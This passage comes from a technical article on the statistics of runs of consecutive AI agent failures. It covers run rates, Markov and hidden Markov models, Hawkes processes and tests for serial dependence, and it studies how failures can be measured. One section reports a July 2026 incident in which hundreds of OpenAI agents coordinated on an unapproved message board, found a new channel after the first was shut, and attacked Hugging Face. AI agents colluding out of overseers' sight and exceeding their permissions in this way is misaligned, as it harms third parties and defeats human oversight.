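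Adding streams together can hide all this. Pan and colleagues totalled self-driving disengagements by manufacturer and month, and noted that the totals do not account for differences between vehicles. Ten disengagements in a month could come from one bad car or ten different ones.

Yevjevich had a similar problem with droughts that cover many rain gauges. His *area-run* adds up the shortfall across places as well as over time. The area can be fixed in advance, such as a single state, or it can be whatever area each drought covers. An operator can likewise fix the set of services to watch, or follow a fault through every service it reaches. Following the fault gives a fuller account of the harm, but a fixed set makes it much easier to count the trials at risk.

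### Counting the Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is especially hard to count. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the main figures in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for a test and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of those took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. An analyst could record this as one event, one run or 700 failures.

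This breach counts as one event when estimating how often such breaches happen. The agents were working together, so their 700 decisions to join are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent would give the share of agents that joined a margin of error of only about 7% of its value, even though the whole episode happened once. Official tallies can omit an incident if it falls below the reporting threshold, as California officials said this breach did.

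Counting 700 failures makes sense for studying how misbehaviour spreads from one agent to another. Even then, the result depends on which agents are in the denominator, since the attackers were 58% of the agents on the message board but at most about 3.5% of all agents launched.

Whether the attack counts as one run depends on how the analyst orders the log. If agents are listed in order of launch, participants may be mixed in with thousands of others that did nothing wrong, and a strict rule could break the attack into many short runs. In calendar time, with a failure defined as an agent taking part in the attack, there is one run lasting a day or two. Its total harm is the damage to Hugging Face, counted once. The run-sum doesn't work here because the 700 agents contributed to a shared harm that can't sensibly be divided among them.

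A broader definition of failure moves the start of the run weeks earlier. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents were already leaving notes for one another in May. OpenAI shut down the channel in early July, and agents found another on 8 July. If unsanctioned communication is the failure, a gap limit of a few days might join the two periods, while a shorter limit would separate them. METR reports that OpenAI had paused a number of evaluations in the meantime. Because fewer agents were running, the gap would be shorter when measured in trials than when measured in days.

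The most defensible way to enter the Hugging Face incident in a recurrence estimate is as one severe event, with its size recorded as about 700 agents and its dates based on a stated definition. Counting it as one event requires evidence that the agents were connected. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that before she helped investigate, she assumed a few agents had broken out separately. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to determine whether copies of a model colluded. An operator could prepare for that question by logging messages between agents along with their failures.

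Engineers outside AI have long had to group related records. Jin and colleagues examined more than 6,000 outages in 18 Microsoft cloud systems between January 2020 and October 2022. An outage had 9.36 related incidents on average, and a quarter of outages had more than ten. Counting each incident as a separate event would therefore make outages look about nine times as frequent as they were. That ratio shouldn't be carried over to AI agents, because Microsoft reserves the word "outage" for severe incidents that involve several services or affect customers, and these are likely to have more related incidents than an ordinary fault.

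## How often long runs occur if failures are independent

A system whose failures are independent will still sometimes fail several times in a row, so a run in the log isn't enough to show that one failure led to the next. An analyst also needs to know how often chance alone would produce a run that long. In the invented queue, where the agent fails on 2% of 1,000,000 tasks a month, chance would produce a run of at least four failures about once every six months, and a run of at least five about once every 27 years.

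The formulas treat the tasks as Bernoulli trials. They come from work on runs of heads in coin tossing, and here a failure takes the place of a head.

### The rate at which runs start

Let *p* be the probability of failure and *q* = 1 − *p* the probability of success. For a strict run of at least *k* failures to start at a given task, the task before it must succeed, and then *k* tasks in a row must fail. The trials are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

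$$\text{rate of runs per trial} = q\,p^k .$$

Schilling's *Long Run Predictions* gets the same result by counting. In *n* trials there are about *nq* successes. A new run can start after each one, and a fraction $p^k$ of them are followed by *k* failures. The factor *q* prevents double counting, since a single run of five failures contains two stretches of four.

For the queue, with *p* = 0.02 and *k* = 4, the rate is 0.98 × 0.00000016, or about one run per 6.4 million tasks. Each failure added to the run length makes such runs 50 times rarer.

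| Length of run | Expected runs per month | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 392 | 1.8 hours |
| 3 or more | 7.8 | 3.8 days |
| 4 or more | 0.16 | 6.4 months |
| 5 or more | 0.0031 | 27 years |
| 6 or more | 0.00006 | 1,330 years |
| 10 or more | 0.00000000001 | 8.3 billion years |

These figures are for strict runs. Suppose instead that a gap of up to *g* successes does not end a run. After any failure, the chance that another comes soon enough to continue the run is $r = 1 - q^{g+1}$. A run starts with a failure that follows more than *g* successes, and it needs *k* − 1 continuations to reach *k* failures, so

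$$\text{rate of gap-tolerant runs per trial} = p\,q^{g+1}\,r^{k-1} .$$

When *g* = 0, this is the strict formula. Allowing gaps of one success raises the expected number of runs with at least four failures from 0.16 a month to 1.2, and allowing gaps of up to 20 successes raises it to about 540. An operator who allows gaps of up to 20 would have to set the threshold for a severe run at 11 or 12 failures to make severe runs about as rare as strict runs of four.

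### The wait for the first run

How long should an operator who has just started the queue expect to wait for four failures in a row? Let $E_k$ be the average number of tasks until the first *k* in a row. The agent must first fail *k* − 1 times in a row, which takes $E_{k-1}$ tasks on average. It then attempts one more task. If that task fails, the wait is over, and if it succeeds, the whole wait starts again. So

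$$E_k = E_{k-1} + 1 + q\,E_k, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E_k = \frac{E_{k-1}+1}{p} .$$

Starting from $E_0 = 0$, the queue has an average wait of 50 tasks for one failure, 2,550 for two in a row, 127,550 for three and 6,377,550 for four. In general,

$$E_k = \frac{1-p^k}{q\,p^k} .$$

Feller (1957) derives this formula by a more general method in *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*. The problem is much older, and Koutras notes that historians attribute it to De Moivre and that statisticians now call the distribution of the wait the "geometric distribution of order *k*", the term to search for.

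The average wait is slightly shorter than the average interval between runs, which is $1/(q\,p^k)$. After one run has reached length *k*, it has to end before another can start, and that takes 1/*q* tasks on average. In the queue, the difference is about one task out of 6.4 million. It matters more with a fair coin, where the first two heads in a row take six tosses on average, but new runs of at least two heads are eight tosses apart on average.

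Feller avoids this difference by restarting the count after every *k* failures, so he would count eight failures in a row as two runs of four. An analyst using his formulas should check that the log follows the same rule, though at a 2% failure rate the choice of rule makes almost no difference to the results.

### The chance of no run

Runs of four are rare in the queue and far apart, so their number should be close to Poisson. The chance of finding none in *n* trials is then

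$$P(\text{no run of } k \text{ in } n) \approx e^{-n q p^k} .$$

In a year of 12 million tasks the expected number of runs is 1.88, and the chance of none is about 15%.

A short recursion gives the exact answer for comparison. Let $a_n$ be the chance of no run of *k* failures in *n* trials. For the first such run to reach length *k* exactly at trial *n*, the last *k* trials must fail, the trial before them must succeed, and there must be no run of *k* before that success. Subtracting this probability gives

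$$a_n = a_{n-1} - q\,p^k\,a_{n-k-1} \qquad (n > k),$$

with $a_n = 1$ when *n* is less than *k*, and $a_k = 1 - p^k$. For a fair coin and *k* = 2, the values for two to five tosses are 0.75, 0.625, 0.5 and 0.40625, which match the exact values in Feller's table. Schilling (1990) developed recursion formulas for the exact distribution of the longest run, which is the same problem, because the longest run is shorter than *k* exactly when no run reaches *k*.

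Here is the comparison for two failures in a row:

| Failure probability | Trials | Exact chance of no run | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.4063 | 0.5353 |
| 2% | 5 | 0.9984 | 0.9980 |
| 2% | 100 | 0.9619 | 0.9616 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 0.1406 | 0.1409 |

The approximation is poor for the coin, where runs of two are common and take up much of the sequence. It works well at 2%. (In five tasks it does overstate the small chance of a run by about a quarter, because it lets a run start at the very last task.) If failures are common, Feller has a better approximation. Find the smallest number *x* above 1 that satisfies $x = 1 + q p^k x^{k+1}$, and then use

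$$a_n \approx \frac{1-px}{(k+1-kx)\,q}\cdot\frac{1}{x^{n+1}} .$$

For five tosses of the coin this gives 0.4058, very close to the exact 0.4063.

Novak (2019), in *Poisson approximation*, gives a limit on the error for the whole distribution of the number of runs, not only for the chance of no runs. He uses the exact mean, $\lambda = p^k\,(1 + (n-k)q)$, which allows for a run that starts at the first trial. The error in any Poisson probability is then at most $(1-e^{-\lambda})(2k+1)p^k$. For runs of four in a year of the queue, this limit is about one in a million. The approximation therefore adds negligible error compared with the assumption that failures are independent.

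### The longest run

The same formula shows how long the worst run is likely to be. The expected number of runs of at least *k* failures is $n q p^k$, which falls as *k* rises. The longest run is typically near the length at which this number reaches one:

$$k^* = \frac{\log(nq)}{\log(1/p)} .$$

For the queue, *k\** is 3.5 after a month, 4.2 after a year and 4.7 after 100 months. It rises by one each time total use grows 50-fold, so an operator whose failures were independent could expand the service greatly without seeing much longer runs, although the number of short runs would grow in proportion to use.

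Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986), in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*, extend this law to runs that a fixed total number of successes may interrupt. The longest interrupted run is longer, but its length still grows at roughly the logarithm of use, plus a term that grows more slowly still. (They also note that their approach carries over to Markov chains.)

### Why the longest run has no smooth limit

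When analysts study the largest value in each month or year of data, they often fit a *Gumbel distribution*, a smooth curve with a long upper tail. For many kinds of continuous data, this curve fits better as the period gets longer. Run lengths are whole numbers, so the distribution of the longest run doesn't converge to a Gumbel curve, however long the period.

Gordon and colleagues explain this by noting that the length of a single run behaves like a continuous exponential variable rounded down to a whole number. The longest run therefore behaves like the largest of about *nq* such exponential variables, rounded down. Before rounding, the largest value follows a Gumbel curve centred near *k\**. The effect of rounding depends on where *k\** falls between two whole numbers, and that position keeps changing as *n* grows.

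The chances for the longest run in the queue show the cycle:

| Period | 3 failures | 4 failures | 5 failures | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 14% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 39% | 59% | 1.8% | under 0.1% |
| 12 months | 15% | 81% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| 50 months | under 0.1% | 85% | 14% | 0.3% |

The row for 50 months is the row for one month shifted one place to the right. Between one and 50 months, the distribution takes other shapes, which all recur over the next fiftyfold increase in use.

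Using the smooth curve without allowing for rounding can cause a serious error. Suppose an analyst wants the chance that the longest run in a month is more than three failures. The correct answer is 14.5%, but reading the chance of exceeding 3 from the curve gives more than 99.9%. Statisticians often allow for whole numbers by moving the cut-off half a unit, but a cut-off of 3.5 still gives 67%. A cut-off of 4 gives the correct answer, because every value from 3 up to 4 becomes 3 when rounded down. The code in *probability of long runs* (Cook, 2012) handles this correctly by adding one to the upper limit before using the curve.

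Rounding matters more when *p* is small. For a fair coin, one toss is less than the natural scale of the Gumbel curve, $1/\ln(1/p)$, so rounding has little effect. Gordon and colleagues approximate the mean longest run as *k\** + 0.577/ln(1/*p*) − 1/2, and find that for a fair coin the error remaining in long sequences is about 0.0000016 of a toss. For the queue, one failure is nearly four times the natural scale. Their approximation of the mean can then be wrong by nearly 0.1 of a failure, which is harmless, but their variance formula is less reliable. It gives 0.19, while the actual variance is 0.13 for a period of one month and 0.27 for 6.4 months. An analyst who fits a Gumbel curve by matching the variance would therefore get different answers from the same queue depending on the period's length. The generalised Pareto model, which describes values above a high threshold, is also continuous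 and needs similar care with short runs.

### Errors in the failure probability

Feller calculates average waits for someone who performs one trial a second. Fifteen successes in a row take 1.5 hours if the chance of success is 0.6, 18.2 hours if it is 0.5, and 18,098 years if it is one in six. The formula raises *p* to the power *k*, so the rate of long runs is extremely sensitive to *p*.

Suppose the operator of the queue estimates the failure rate as 2.2% when it is really 2%. The estimate is 10% too high, and the estimated rate of runs of four is too high by a factor of

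$$1.1^4 \times \frac{0.978}{0.98} \approx 1.46 .$$

Overestimating the failure probability by 10% shortens the estimated return period from 6.4 months to 4.4. An estimate of 1.8% would give 9.7 months. The error grows with the length of the run, and for runs of ten the same overestimate makes their estimated rate 2.6 times too high. The mistake would not be visible in the longest run, because *k\** for a month only rises from 3.5 to 3.6.

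If failures are independent, chance variation in a full log is too small to cause an error like this. A month of the queue contains about 20,000 failures, enough to estimate *p* with a standard error below 1% of its value. But if the operator grades only 5,000 tasks and finds 100 failures, the standard error is about 10%. A stricter reviewer could easily change the estimate by as much, and a bigger log would not correct that.

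### Comparing a log with the baseline

Although its assumption is unrealistic, the independent model is a useful reference for spotting an excess of long runs, and geneticists use it this way. A chapter from the National Academies Press gives the example of an RNA molecule 1,541 letters long, in which each letter has an even chance of being of type R. The longest run of Rs should typically be about 10 or 11. Under the Poisson approximation, the chance of a run of at least 14 is about 4.6%, so a run that long would be mildly surprising but not strong evidence of an excess.

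The comparison is far more decisive for a bad outage. If all of the queue's failures each month came in 20 outages of 1,000 tasks each, the baseline would still predict a run of ten only once in 8.3 billion years. A single run of 50 would be enough to reject the baseline, since independent failures would produce one about every 10⁸⁵ tasks.

Short runs can reveal a smaller excess over the baseline than long runs can. The baseline predicts 392 runs a month of at least two failures, with a standard deviation of about 20, so 500 in a month would be very hard to attribute to chance. Runs of four are much less useful, because under the baseline most months would contain none and one such run has a 14.5% chance of occurring anyway.

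The baseline can understate the excess if outages have raised the estimate of *p*. Suppose outages cause half of the queue's failures and the rest are scattered, so the failure rate outside outages is about 1%. At that rate, independent failures would produce a run of four about once in 101 months rather than once in 6.4 months. The analyst should calculate the baseline both with and without the known outages.

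An excess of long runs also does not show that one failure caused another, because a change in the failure rate can produce the same excess. If the rate is 1% for half of the year and 3% for the other half, the expected number of runs of four in the year is about 4.8, compared with 1.9 at a constant 2%, and nearly all of them occur in the half with the higher rate. Calculating the baseline separately for each month and adding the results removes this part of the excess, but not the part caused by changes in the failure rate from one hour to the next.

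## When one failure makes the next more likely

Suppose a task in the invented queue has a 30% chance of failing whenever the task before it failed. If the overall failure rate is still 2%, runs of four or more failures will occur about 378 times a month. If failures were independent, such runs would occur about once in six months. Failures show *serial dependence* when a failure now changes, or carries information about, the chance of failure on later trials.

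Serial dependence has three main sources. An error can lead to later ones, as when an agent saves a wrong account number in its notes and keeps using it. Failures on many tasks can share a cause, such as a bad software release or an outage. The work can also come in easy and hard periods, so failures cluster even though no failure affects another and nothing has broken. All three produce long runs, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

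### A chain with one step of memory

The simplest model of dependence is a *two-state Markov chain*, in which the chance of failure depends only on whether the previous task failed. Let *a* be the chance of failure after a failure (the repeat probability) and *b* the chance of failure after a success. Every failure follows either a failure or a success, so the overall failure rate *p* satisfies

$$p = p\,a + (1-p)\,b .$$

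A run starts when a failure follows a success, which happens at a rate of (1 − *p*)*b* per task. By the equation above, this equals *p*(1 − *a*). The run reaches *k* failures if *k* − 1 more follow the first, each with probability *a*, so

$$\text{rate of runs of at least } k = p\,(1-a)\,a^{k-1} .$$

When *a* equals *p*, a failure carries no information about the next task, and this becomes the formula for independent failures.

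With *p* = 0.02 and *a* = 0.3, the rate of runs of four is 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.027, or 378 per million tasks. Runs of ten occur about once every 3.6 months, compared with once every 8.3 billion years if failures were independent. Each additional failure in the run length makes runs about three times rarer, instead of 50 times. The chance of failure after a success falls only from 2% to 1.4%.

*a* is easy to estimate from a full log because it is the share of failures followed by another failure. A month of the queue has about 20,000 failures, enough to estimate *a* to within about 1% of its value. A 1% error in *a* produces an error of about 9% in the estimated rate of runs of ten, which is tolerable.

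The assumption that *a* stays the same throughout a run is a much bigger worry. An agent may recover easily from one mistake but rarely from five. An analyst can check by calculating what share of runs continue after the first failure, after the second, and so on. If the share keeps rising, the formula underestimates the number of long runs. The formula can also describe outages poorly. For the queue to have a run of 50 once in 100 months, *a* would have to be about 0.77, and a chain with that value would also produce thousands of shorter runs every month.

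### Easy and hard periods

Now suppose that the agent fails on 1% of tasks for 95% of the time and on 21% of tasks for the other 5%, perhaps because a difficult type of request arrives in batches. Each period lasts thousands of tasks, and failures within it are independent. The overall failure rate is still 2% (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.21). Applying the formula for independent failures to each kind of period gives

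$$10^6 \times \left(0.95 \times 0.99 \times 0.01^4 + 0.05 \times 0.79 \times 0.21^4\right) \approx 77$$

runs of at least four failures a month. Nearly all of them occur in the hard periods.

| Length of run | Independent failures | 30% repeat probability | Easy and hard periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 392 | 4,200 | 1,836 |
| 3 or more | 7.8 | 1,260 | 367 |
| 4 or more | 0.16 | 378 | 77 |
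| 6 or more | 0.00006 | 34 | 3.4 |
| 10 or more | 0.00000000001 | 0.28 | 0.0066 |

The table gives expected runs per month, and all three versions of the queue fail on 2% of tasks.

In a log from the queue with easy and hard periods, failures would appear to cause one another. Another failure follows 11.5% of failures, nearly six times the overall rate, because the queue is probably in a hard period when a failure occurs. An analyst who put 11.5% into the Markov formula would get 27 runs of four a month instead of the true 77. For runs of ten, the formula would give one every 1,300 years, when the true figure is about one every 13. The check on *a* would reveal the mistake, because the share of runs that continue rises from about 10% after the first failure to 20% after the second.

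Benchmark results show this kind of mixture clearly. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analyses a test in which 22 models each attempted 108 office and programming tasks three times. The attempts ran separately, so one failure could not influence the next. Yet 65.0% of model-task pairs failed all three times, and 12.5% succeeded all three times. If every attempt had had the same chance of success (about 24%), those figures would have been only 45% and about 1%. By Lee's counts, when a model failed one attempt at a task, another of its attempts at that task failed 90% of the time, compared with 76% for attempts in general. Some of this pattern comes from differences between models, so a log from a single agent would probably show a weaker effect.

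Differences in difficulty can even reverse a finding. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Mehtiyev and Assunção found across 9,374 attempts that programming agents failed more often when they took more steps, but less often after controlling for task difficulty. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, so the overall pattern doesn't show that errors build up during an attempt. An analyst who wants to measure how one failure influences the next should therefore compare tasks of similar difficulty or, better, run an experiment.

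### Experiments with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers scored each addition against the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make every later answer wrong.

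The models became less accurate as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even with an error-free history, so the length of the conversation caused part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of inserted errors rose. Because the researchers chose the errors, a run of harder tasks cannot explain this second effect, which they call *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues the pattern in the conversation, including a pattern of mistakes.

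Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that did not reason first, removing the earlier history reduced the effect, and asking them to check their own work did not eliminate it. The size of the effect in a deployed agent therefore depends heavily on which model the operator uses and what history the agent keeps.

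A second experiment shows how a single error can turn into a run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a ledger to fill in. At each step the model had to write the number of records processed so far, which only meant adding one. It made no counting errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 trials, the model's count was still exactly 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. With a reminder of the correct count before every message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 trials.

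This mechanism differs from self-conditioning. The model still adds one correctly, but it starts from a wrong number, so every later count is wrong until something corrects it. An agent that carries a balance, a date or a customer's identity from task to task could fail in the same way.

Serval also put irrelevant text before each step, without planting any errors. The count went wrong in all 20 trials, and on one of the two machines used, 5,072 of 8,000 lines had a wrong count. Those errors came from only 20 trials, so they give much less information about how often such runs start than their number suggests. Serval therefore based the margins of error on differences between whole trials, not between lines. An analyst with a deployment log should likewise treat runs or longer blocks of work as the units of analysis.

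Evidence from more realistic work is less conclusive because nobody planted the errors. Lee compared the tools that agents used with those most common in other models' successful attempts at the same task. After an unusual choice of tool, the next choice was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee interprets this as self-reinforcing drift. But an unusual choice is not necessarily a failure, and a problem during one attempt, such as a broken tool, could cause several unusual choices in a row without any of them influencing the next.

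An error's effects can also take a long time to appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent attempts in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. A test that compares only neighbouring tasks would miss such delayed effects.

### Outages and other shared causes

No experiment is needed to show that an outage makes many tasks fail. What is missing is data on how many fail in succession. Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, collected 3,087 public reports from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, covering 2016 to 2024. They list hardware and software faults, deployment errors, network disruptions and security breaches among the reasons cloud services fail. One Amazon notice describes more than four hours of delays in processing log data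 in Ireland. The invented queue would handle about 5,900 tasks in that time, but the notice gives no count of the records affected. (An outage in a logging service can also delay the very records an analyst needs.)

At the Microsoft AI service that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, nearly every serious incident affected only one endpoint. If an analyst pooled all the endpoints into one log, other customers' successes would appear in the middle of an outage, and the analyst might count one long run of failures as many short ones.

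A bad release is easier to study than most outages because the operator knows when it happened. If failures rise in every stream within minutes of an update and fall when engineers withdraw it, the update is probably responsible. A gradual change in the mix of requests is harder to trace because the log has no start date for it.

### Tests for serial dependence

The *Wald–Wolfowitz runs test* checks whether failures and successes come in a random order. It counts unbroken strings of either outcome, so strings of successes count too. If the log has *F* failures and *S* successes in *N* trials, and the order is random, the number of strings has mean and variance

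$$\mu = \frac{2FS}{N} + 1, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{(\mu-1)(\mu-2)}{N-1} .$$

Clustering produces fewer strings than a random order would. The log of 40 tasks used earlier to illustrate run rules has 15 failures, 25 successes and 13 strings. A random order would give 19.75 strings on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9. The log's count is 2.3 standard deviations below that average, and a count that low would occur by chance between 1% and 2% of the time. However, the two minutes covering these 40 tasks were chosen because they were unusually bad, and an analyst who picks a stretch for its long runs will naturally find evidence of clustering. The test should cover the whole log or a period chosen in advance.

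The test can also mislead when failures are rare. Suppose a log of 1,000 tasks has five failures and two of them are consecutive. The number of strings is then 6.5 standard deviations below the mean, which looks like overwhelming evidence against a random order, but a random order would produce at least one such pair about 2% of the time. The normal approximation is useless here, and it is safer to shuffle the log thousands of times and count how often the shuffled versions have as few strings as the original.

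With a million tasks, by contrast, the test will detect dependence too weak to matter. It also does not identify the cause. The expected number of strings in a month of the queue is 39,201 for a random order, about 28,000 with a 30% repeat probability, and about 35,400 with easy and hard periods. The standard deviation is only 39, so the test would decisively reject a random order in either of the last two cases.

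*Autocorrelation*, the correlation between the outcomes of tasks a fixed distance apart, is more informative. With a 30% repeat probability, it is 0.29 for neighbouring tasks, 0.08 for tasks two apart and 0.002 for tasks five apart. With easy and hard periods, it is only about 0.10 for neighbouring tasks, but it is still about 0.10 for tasks 100 apart because two such tasks usually fall in the same period. A slow decline therefore suggests a persistent condition, though not necessarily a change in the work. Serval's wrong counts would also produce a high autocorrelation over long distances, because the error persisted.

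Another approach is to split the log into blocks, count the failures in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. For rare independent failures, this ratio is close to 1. The blocks should contain equal numbers of tasks rather than cover equal lengths of time, because busy hours would have more failures simply from having more work.

The ratio also depends on the block length. With a 30% repeat probability, it is about 1.7 for one-minute blocks of work and 1.8 for one-hour blocks. When easy and hard periods each last many hours, it rises from about 3 to about 130. An analyst should therefore calculate the ratio for several block lengths. If it soon levels off, the dependence is brief, and if it keeps growing, the failure rate is probably changing over longer periods.

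The ratio of variance to mean is much harder to interpret for public incident counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports ratios of 12 to 14 for self-driving vehicle and deepfake incidents. But counting vehicle incidents by the month in which they happened gave a ratio of only 1.2, and a model of deepfake incidents that allowed for how widely the software tools had spread gave 1.85. The larger vehicle ratio appears to come from counting incidents by report date, since news attention can itself cause reports to cluster. None of these ratios is evidence that one AI failure caused another.

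### Hidden Markov models

A *hidden Markov model* describes a system that switches between conditions the log does not record, such as "normal" and "degraded". Each condition has its own failure probability, and the chance of switching depends only on the current condition. If the condition is known, failures are independent of each other. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues used this type of model for consecutive successes in long conversations.

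The queue with easy and hard periods fits this description if the hard periods last 10,000 tasks on average and the easy ones 190,000. The fitted model also gives the rate of long runs. Let π be the share of time spent in each condition, *T* the matrix of switching probabilities, and $D_s$ and $D_f$ diagonal matrices of the chances of success and failure in each condition. Then

$$\text{rate of runs of at least } k = \pi D_s (T D_f)^k \mathbf{1},$$

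where **1** is a column of ones that adds up the results. Reading from left to right, the formula requires one success and then *k* failures, with a chance to switch condition before each task. With only one condition, it reduces to the formula for independent failures.

To fit the model, an analyst needs the outcomes in order and enough examples of each condition. A million tasks may be less data than it sounds, because with the lengths above, the queue has only about five hard periods a month. The monthly number of runs of four would average 77 with a standard deviation of about 47, whereas a Poisson process with the same mean has a standard deviation of about 9. One month could easily have 30 such runs and the next 130, even if nothing had changed.

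The model can fail altogether when the log is sparse. Abraham and colleagues had 75 vehicle incidents in 128 months, and more than half of those months had none. They fitted a hidden Markov model with six conditions that treated monthly counts as continuous, bell-shaped measurements. The counts only ranged from 0 to 4, and the model gave each number its own condition. They acknowledge that a version designed for counts would be more suitable, but it would still lack information about what happens within a month.

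### Self-exciting models

In a *Hawkes process*, each failure temporarily raises the rate of further failures. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. As Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, the rate of events at time *t* is

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 + \sum_{t_i < t} \alpha\, e^{-\beta(t-t_i)},$$

in the most common version. Here $\lambda_0$ is the background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of earlier events. Each event raises the rate by α, and this effect fades at a speed set by β. An event directly triggers η = α/β others on average, a number called the *branching ratio*. If η is below 1, each background event produces a cluster with an average size of 1/(1 − η). If η is 1 or more, the process has no stable average rate.

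If the queue had 14,000 background failures a month and a branching ratio of 0.3, total failures would average 14,000/0.7, or 20,000 a month. The average cluster would have 1.43 failures, the same as the average run in the Markov chain with a 30% repeat probability.

But clusters are not necessarily runs. If a failure mostly triggers others within seconds, they may well be consecutive. If the triggered failures are spread over the next half-hour, there will be hundreds of successes among them, and strict runs will hardly become longer. To get from a Hawkes process to a rate of severe runs, an analyst usually has to simulate the log many times and apply the run rule to each simulation. (Extreme-value methods have their own summary of clustering, the extremal index.)

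The basic model assumes that event times are exact and that no two events happen at once. Real logs often violate these assumptions. In *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes*, Brisley, Ross and colleagues (2023) studied violent incidents in a psychiatric hospital, where staff recorded times by hand, usually rounded to five minutes. About 11% of events shared a five-minute slot with another event. The researchers used a version of the model for time slots and allowed the background rate to vary by time of day. This model predicted incidents better than the alternatives they tried.

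Brisley and colleagues modelled 12 wards with about 5,200 recorded incidents in total and at least 81 in each. They left out five communal areas with fewer than 40 each because that was too few to fit an accurate model. Abraham and colleagues considered Hawkes models but decided against them because their 75 vehicle incidents and 296 deepfake incidents were too sparse for reliable estimates. The invented queue would have plenty of individual failures, but an operator with a dozen outages could not use this method to learn whether one outage triggers another.

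A Hawkes process also needs the right background rate. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (Reinhart, 2017) contrasts it with models in which the rate varies independently of past events. If the background rate varies but the analyst assumes it is constant, the model may attribute every busy period to a chain of triggered failures. Reinhart describes methods for estimating which events were triggered and which belonged to the background, but their accuracy depends on the assumptions about both.

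### Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

Sometimes no amount of data on outcomes can show whether failures cause one another or share a cause. Suppose every failure in the queue happens during an outage, every task fails while the outage lasts, and service has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning after each task. Outages would then average 1,000 failures, and 20 a month would account for the whole 2% failure rate. Now suppose there are no outages, but each failure has a 99.9% chance of making the next task fail. If the overall failure rate is the same, every possible log has the same probability under both descriptions.

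The operator therefore needs evidence from outside the sequence of outcomes. The best way to get it is to have the software clear the agent's memory after a randomly chosen half of the failures. If the repeat probability is 30% and errors in memory account for all of it, clearing the memory should reduce it to nearly 1.4%, the probability of failure after a success. If the cause is a broken payment service, the repeat probability should stay at about 30% whether or not the memory is cleared. The queue has 2,000 failures in three days, so each group would have about 1,000, and even a partial effect would be easy to see.

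Clearing the memory might also remove a shared cause, such as a faulty document that several tasks used. Running the same task at the same time on a second agent with its own memory helps. If both fail, the cause is probably a shared fault or a hard task rather than the first agent's memory. Retrying the next day can help tell those two apart, since outages are usually temporary. Comparing two agents is less reliable if they can communicate, as agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

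The right remedy depends on the result. If errors in memory are the cause, the operator can clear the memory, correct the stored facts or stop the agent after a few failures. Suppose a fix halves the repeat probability from 30% to 15% but does not affect the chance of failure after a success. Runs of four fall from 378 a month to 47, while the overall failure rate drops from 2% to about 1.65%. An operator who watched only the failure rate might conclude that the fix had hardly worked.

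Restarting can also help with longer tasks. Lee estimates that restarting the one-third of attempts that had drifted furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. This estimate comes from existing records, not a trial. Reminders also need testing. Serval's reminder of the correct count worked, but repeating the ledger's rules before each step led to mistakes in spotting duplicate records within 25 steps in every trial.

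When failures share a cause, such as a failed supplier or a bad release, the operator needs a backup supplier and gradual releases that can be undone quickly. Clearing the memory fixes neither problem, and automatic retries can make an overloaded service worse. If the runs come from hard periods, resets don't help either, and the queue would still have about 77 runs of four a month. The operator would do better to identify difficult requests on arrival and send them to a more capable model or a person, or to have extra staff ready when a batch is due.

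## Extreme-value estimates for the worst runs

Extreme-value methods use the worst runs in a log to estimate how often even worse ones occur. They don't require a model of how one failure leads to the next, so they suit an operator who has a record of past outages but can't explain them all. However, the estimates depend heavily on how quickly runs become rarer as they become more severe, and most logs contain little evidence about that.

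Extreme-value methods work best with a continuous measure of a run's size, such as the total staff time needed to repair the run.

### Block maxima and threshold exceedances

An analyst using *block maxima* divides the log into equal periods, such as years, and keeps only the worst run in each. For many kinds of continuous data, the worst value in a long period approximately follows the *generalised extreme-value distribution*:

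$$P(\text{worst run} \le x) = \exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}.$$

Here μ sets the location of the curve, *s* its spread and ξ (the Greek letter xi) its shape. The Gumbel distribution is the special case where ξ is zero.

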